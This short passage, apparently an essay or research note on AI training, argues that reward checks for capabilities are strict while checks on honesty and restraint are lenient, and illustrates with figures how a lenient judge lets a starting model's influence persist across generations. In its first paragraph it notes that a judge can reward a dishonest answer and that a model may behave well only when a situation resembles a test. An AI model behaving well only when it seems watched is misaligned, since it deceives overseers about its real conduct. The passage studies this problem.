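For capabilities, fitting the world and following rewards often lead to the same result, because the reward depends partly on facts about the world, such as whether a program passes its tests or a checker accepts a proof. Such checks are much harder to build for honesty or restraint. A judge can reward a dishonest answer, and a model may behave well only when the situation resembles a test.

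Weaker checks also make the starting model's influence last longer. In the example of summary lengths, 27% of a small initial gap remains after five generations if the judge accepts summaries within 40 words of its target length, and 86% remains if it accepts those within 60. If outside checks on values are lenient like the second judge and those on capabilities are strict like the first, today's models are a better guide to the values of models in 2029 than to their capabilities. A developer could reduce the influence of today's models on later models' values within a few generations by introducing a strict, independent check on values.
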